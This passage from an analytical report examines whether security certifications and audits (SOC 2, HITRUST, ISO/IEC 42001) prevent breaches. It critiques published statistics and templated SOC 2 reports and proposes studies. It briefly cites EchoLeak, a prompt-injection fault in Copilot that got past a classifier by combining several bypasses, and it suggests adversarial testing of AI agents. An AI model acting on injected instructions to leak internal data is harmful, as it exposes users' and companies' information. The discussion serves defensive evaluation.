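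| Requirement | EchoLeak | McHire |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Would name prompt injection, which Microsoft already knew about | Would name weak passwords |
| Audit of whether controls operate | Would probably miss it | Would find it if the auditor examined that account |
| Adversarial testing | Would find it if testers combined several bypasses | Would find it with a routine attack on the login page |
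| Limits in ordinary software | Would stop it if they kept internal data out of anything sent to outsiders | Would stop applicants' records from opening for the wrong user |

No framework requirement would, by itself, have ensured that a company found EchoLeak. A company could run a few hundred simple prompt injections, see the classifier block them all, and conclude that it had met ETSI's requirement on adversarial attacks.

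Neither case shows that certification failed, because that would require a certificate that covered the faulty feature on the date of the fault. For EchoLeak, a researcher would have to check whether the scope statements in force in January 2025 included Copilot itself, since a certificate for Microsoft's data centres or its general management system would not count. If a management-system certificate covered Copilot, the four months between report and repair would be a fairer test of it than the original fault, because such a certificate concerns how a company handles problems.

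Famous cases are also a poor guide to how often certified products fail. Large sellers tend to hold many certificates, and security researchers tend to examine large sellers' products, so most well-known faults would be found at certified companies even if certificates worked well. The retailer can use a case report to decide what to ask its seller, such as whether testers have tried to combine bypasses, but not to estimate a failure rate, because the report doesn't give the total number of certified products.

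### Scoring standards against known threats

Another way to study the problem is to look for gaps in the standards. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan et al., 2025) examines NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read each document line by line for recommendations that could weaken security if a company followed them as written. They rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4. Four industry experts then reviewed some of the concerns, mainly the serious ones, and the team dropped those that fewer than three experts accepted.

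The researchers found 136 concerns, many about vague wording, such as a recommendation to use "appropriate" technical measures. They report that the NIST framework does not address 69.23% of the identified risks and that 80% of the toolkit's high-risk concerns remain unresolved.

These percentages are much less informative than they look. The formula behind them is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{concerns rated high or extremely high}}{\text{all concerns found}}$$

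The score is the percentage of a standard's flaws that are serious, so it doesn't reflect what the standard does well. A standard with one serious flaw and no others would score 100%, while one with 50 serious flaws and 50 minor ones would score 50%.

The published numbers also conflict. Madhavan and colleagues' results table lists 19 high or extremely high concerns out of 30 for the ICO toolkit, which is 63%, not 80%. The table has 78 concerns for ALTAI and 28 for the NIST framework, but they count 28 when discussing ALTAI. The NIST figure of 69.23% equals 54 out of 78 and can't be a whole number out of 28, so the table may have swapped the two. Even after swapping them back, the NIST figure would be 63%, not 69.23%.

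Some of the real-world examples don't support the argument either, because they happened before any of the three documents existed. Microsoft's Tay chatbot began posting offensive messages in 2016, and Google+ exposed users' data in 2018. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that the toolkit and ALTAI were not meant to be security standards. Their specific complaints are still useful to anyone revising the documents.

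*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) makes a simpler version of the criticism, that the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 require companies to assess risk but do not prescribe how. This version is better supported because readers can confirm it from the documents without a scoring system.

Certifiers also score their own standards, and get very different results. According to TechIntelPro's *HITRUST Q1 2026 Report Highlights Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026), HITRUST found that its AI security certification covers more than 97% of the attack techniques against AI that it observed. Coverage is easier to achieve than it sounds, because a requirement can address a technique without stopping it every time. In HITRUST's analysis of its basic assessment for ordinary systems, a single requirement, a formal process for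 granting access privileges, addresses 37.5% of attack techniques. Such a process is valuable, but it may not stop every attack that uses those techniques. Microsoft's classifier, for example, addressed the technique used in EchoLeak but did not stop it.

### HITRUST's breach rates

HITRUST also publishes how many of its customers had breaches, which is much rarer and more useful. In its *2026 Trust Report* (2026), 99.62% of certified environments (the sets of systems that each certificate covers) reported no breach in 2025, up from 99.36% in 2022.

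HITRUST's contracts require customers to report any breach in a certified environment. Outside assessors also ask about breaches a year into HITRUST's largest type of assessment, and HITRUST's staff search public sources for unreported breaches. These checks can't count breaches that a customer never noticed, and public sources may not help much with those that customers noticed but didn't report. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit, reports in *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) that only 24% of breach notices in the first half of 2026 gave details of how the attackers got in.

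HITRUST compares its breach rate of 0.38% with surveys in which 40% or more of companies had suffered a breach, and suggests that its kind of certification "materially reduces the likelihood of a breach". The comparison is very weak because the British survey it cites counts attacks as well as breaches, and two of the others, as HITRUST quotes them, don't specify a period in which the breaches occurred.

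The surveys also count whole companies, while HITRUST counts environments. Suppose a company has 50 separate systems, each with a 1% chance of a breach in a year, and has certified one of them. If the certificate has no effect and breaches are independent, the certified system's chance of a breach is 1%, but the company's is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

Most of the gap that HITRUST reports could come from this difference alone.

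Even a fair comparison would be subject to a selection effect, because companies that apply for a certificate differ from those that don't. An invented example with 1,000 sellers shows how large the effect can be. Careful sellers have a 1% chance of a breach each year, and careless ones have a 6% chance. Careful sellers are more likely to get certified, so certified sellers have a lower expected breach rate even though the certificate doesn't change either group's risk.

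| | Careful sellers | Careless sellers | Expected breaches | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 200 | 50 | 5 | 2.0% |
| Not certified | 100 | 650 | 40 | 5.3% |

Certified sellers could have 62% fewer breaches per company even if certification prevented none, because careful companies may be more likely to get certified. In that case, a certificate would still help a retailer choose between two sellers, but a retailer would gain nothing by making its existing seller get certified. HITRUST's figures don't show whether certification makes companies safer or only identifies those that are already careful.

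HITRUST also checked the 50 largest health-data breaches on a US government list for 2025 and found that none happened in a certified environment. The strength of this evidence depends on what share of the organisations that could have appeared on the list were certified. If 2% were, and certification made no difference, there would be a 36% chance of finding none in the top 50. If 10% were, the chance would be only about 0.5%.

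The fall in the breach rate from 0.59% in 2024 to 0.38% in 2025 is also hard to interpret. With 1,000 certified environments, that would be a fall from about six breaches to about four, which could easily be due to chance.

Some evidence suggests that repeated assessment changes what companies do. At HITRUST's middle level of assessment, returning customers needed an average of 2.6 plans to correct weaknesses, compared with 5.2 for all customers. The returning customers may have fixed real problems or learned what assessors look for. Some of the weakest companies may also not have come back, which would lower the average.

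None of these figures is specific to AI systems. HITRUST's breach rates cover all certified environments, and its AI certification has existed only since late 2024. If an AI refund agent paid false claims, the failure might not be counted as a breach, since the retailer could lose money without anyone stealing data.

### Counting breaches or counting people

Even with good breach records, researchers can reach opposite conclusions depending on what they count. In the first half of 2026, US authorities published 5,429 breach filings. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) matched these to 1,969 separate breaches affecting at least 343 million people. An attack on the school software Canvas accounted for 275 million of them.

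If researchers compared certified and uncertified companies by the number of people affected, the result would depend almost entirely on which group included Canvas's owner, because the Canvas breach affected so many people. Counting breaches instead would give every incident equal weight, however small. Researchers should probably report both measures, then repeat the comparison without the largest breach as a check.

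### SOC 2 reports that look alike

Measuring the effect of SOC 2 is harder still if some reports are based on little work. In *Delve*, published in March 2026, the anonymous writer DeepDelver accused the startup Delve, which automates audit preparation, of producing false evidence and sending customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. According to Development Corporate, the investigation found identical text, including the same grammatical errors, in 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports.

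Delve denies the accusations. It says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that it supplied standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Some identical text is innocent, since many small software companies use the same cloud services and similar password rules. Identical risk assessments and test procedures are harder to defend, because an auditor is supposed to choose the tests after learning how the company works.

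The concern extends beyond one startup. A month before the allegations, auditors described the problem in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026). Dozens of software vendors now sell tools that gather audit evidence automatically. Auditors welcome the tools, but some vendors promise results within weeks or even hours and refer their customers to a network of small accounting firms. Terry O'Brien of Schellman said that five reports from such a source might differ only in the client's logo.

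The seller chooses and pays the auditor, which makes the problem worse. Suppose one auditor offers the refund agent's seller a ten-week examination for £40,000, and another offers a two-week examination for £8,000. If customers accept either report without reading it, the seller has little reason to pay for the longer one. The more thorough auditor is also more likely to find exceptions, which the seller would have to explain. AIUC's combined roles create a similar conflict.

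A vendor that stands between the auditor and its client can weaken the auditor's position further. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) lists arrangements that may threaten an auditor's independence, such as relying on one vendor for most referrals or accepting the vendor's deadline. Some contracts let the vendor set the audit fee, or require the auditor to pay the vendor for access to evidence. If the auditor can't remove a serious threat to its independence, it should turn down the work.

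### The AICPA's measures in 2026

The AICPA is responding mainly through peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm check the quality of its work. The AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (May 2026) includes an article on the hours firms spend on SOC 2 engagements as a risk factor.

The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that, under the new approach, reviewers often need to see more than one SOC 2 file, because a templated file can look good on its own. They should ask how the firm uses outside platforms and whether its timelines are reasonable. If the risk seems high, they may select about five engagements from different partners and compare them with one another and with the previous year's reports. Reports with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards, and the reviewer should class the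 engagements as "nonconforming".

A firm with such engagements is more likely to receive a deficiency in its peer review and may have to let an outsider review its completed work. The AICPA planned to start contacting the leaders of scheduled reviews on 1 June, early enough to influence which files they choose. It is also considering a "SOC Quality Center", which could give participating firms a badge of quality.

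Comparing reports is a good idea because it targets something reviewers can see. But peer review happens after the reports have gone out, so it won't help a retailer that has already accepted a bad one. It also checks only whether auditors tailored their work to the client, so it can miss audits that didn't cover the most important AI risks, such as prompt injection.

The retailer can do some of this checking itself. It can ask for the auditor's peer review results and check whether the report describes the refund agent's payment tool or only a generic cloud service. Tests that consist only of asking staff questions are a warning sign. If two of the retailer's suppliers used the same auditor, it could compare their reports in about an hour.

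### Faster purchasing and liability

Defenders of certificates can argue that preventing breaches is only one of their purposes. Buyers increasingly use SOC 2 reports to evaluate sellers, according to *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (Underhill, 2026), and a shared report can save a lot of work even if it has no effect on breaches. If a seller's 150 customers each spend two hours reading the report instead of 12 hours on their own security questionnaires, the total falls from 1,800 hours to 300.

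A report can also help settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. In a dispute, a customer could rely on the assertion signed by the seller's management. The contract could also require the seller to keep its certificate and to pay for losses if a listed control was not in place.

This protection is weaker than many buyers may assume. IANS Research warns that if certificates are flawed, liability may fall on the companies that relied on them. According to KPMG's *Beyond checkbox*, an audited company loses credibility if its auditor breaks the independence rules. If a refund agent leaks a shopper's address, the shopper will probably complain to the retailer first, whatever certificate the agent's seller holds. The retailer's contract with the seller determines how much of the cost the retailer can recover.

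The defence also helps to explain why templated reports exist. If customers want a report mainly to complete a purchase, sellers will look for the fastest and cheapest one that customers accept. Customers can change this by rejecting bad reports. Jeff Cook, an auditor on the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, told the Journal of Accountancy that a rejected report is "not worth the paper it's on".

### Separating the effect of certification from selection

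HITRUST could produce better evidence from records it already has. In its largest assessment, a company must score at least 62 in every subject area to get a certificate. Companies that scored 61 and 63 in their weakest area are probably very similar, so a difference in their breaches over three years would be more likely to come from the certificate. The groups might be too small for a clear answer, because breaches are rare and a company that narrowly fails can fix its problems and try again. HITRUST could start more simply by publishing breach rates by score. If companies that score 85 have as many breaches as those that score 65, the score probably measures the wrong things.

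Regulators could also require companies to state in breach notices how the attacker got in, whether an AI system was involved, and which certificates covered the affected system at the time of the breach. Researchers could then examine every reported case, not only the famous ones, in the way EchoLeak should be examined.

The clearest evidence would come from an experiment. An insurer could offer free certification to companies that have asked for it but don't have it yet, and draw lots to decide which half gets certified this year and which half two years later. Since every company wanted a certificate, the two groups should be equally careful at the start. The insurer would record breaches and claims the same way in both groups.

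If certification cut the annual breach rate from 4% to 2%, such a trial would need about 1,140 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year. At £20,000 per company, certifying one group would cost about £23 million.

A cheaper study of AI agents would use test attacks instead of waiting for breaches. Testers who don't know which companies are certified would attack every agent with the same budget. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on average against uncertified agents, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between agents. About 100 agents in each group would be enough to detect a fall to 6% among certified agents, and certifying the first group would cost £2 million. The researchers could also split that group between ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, though they would need more agents to compare the two. The tests should include each company's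 own settings.
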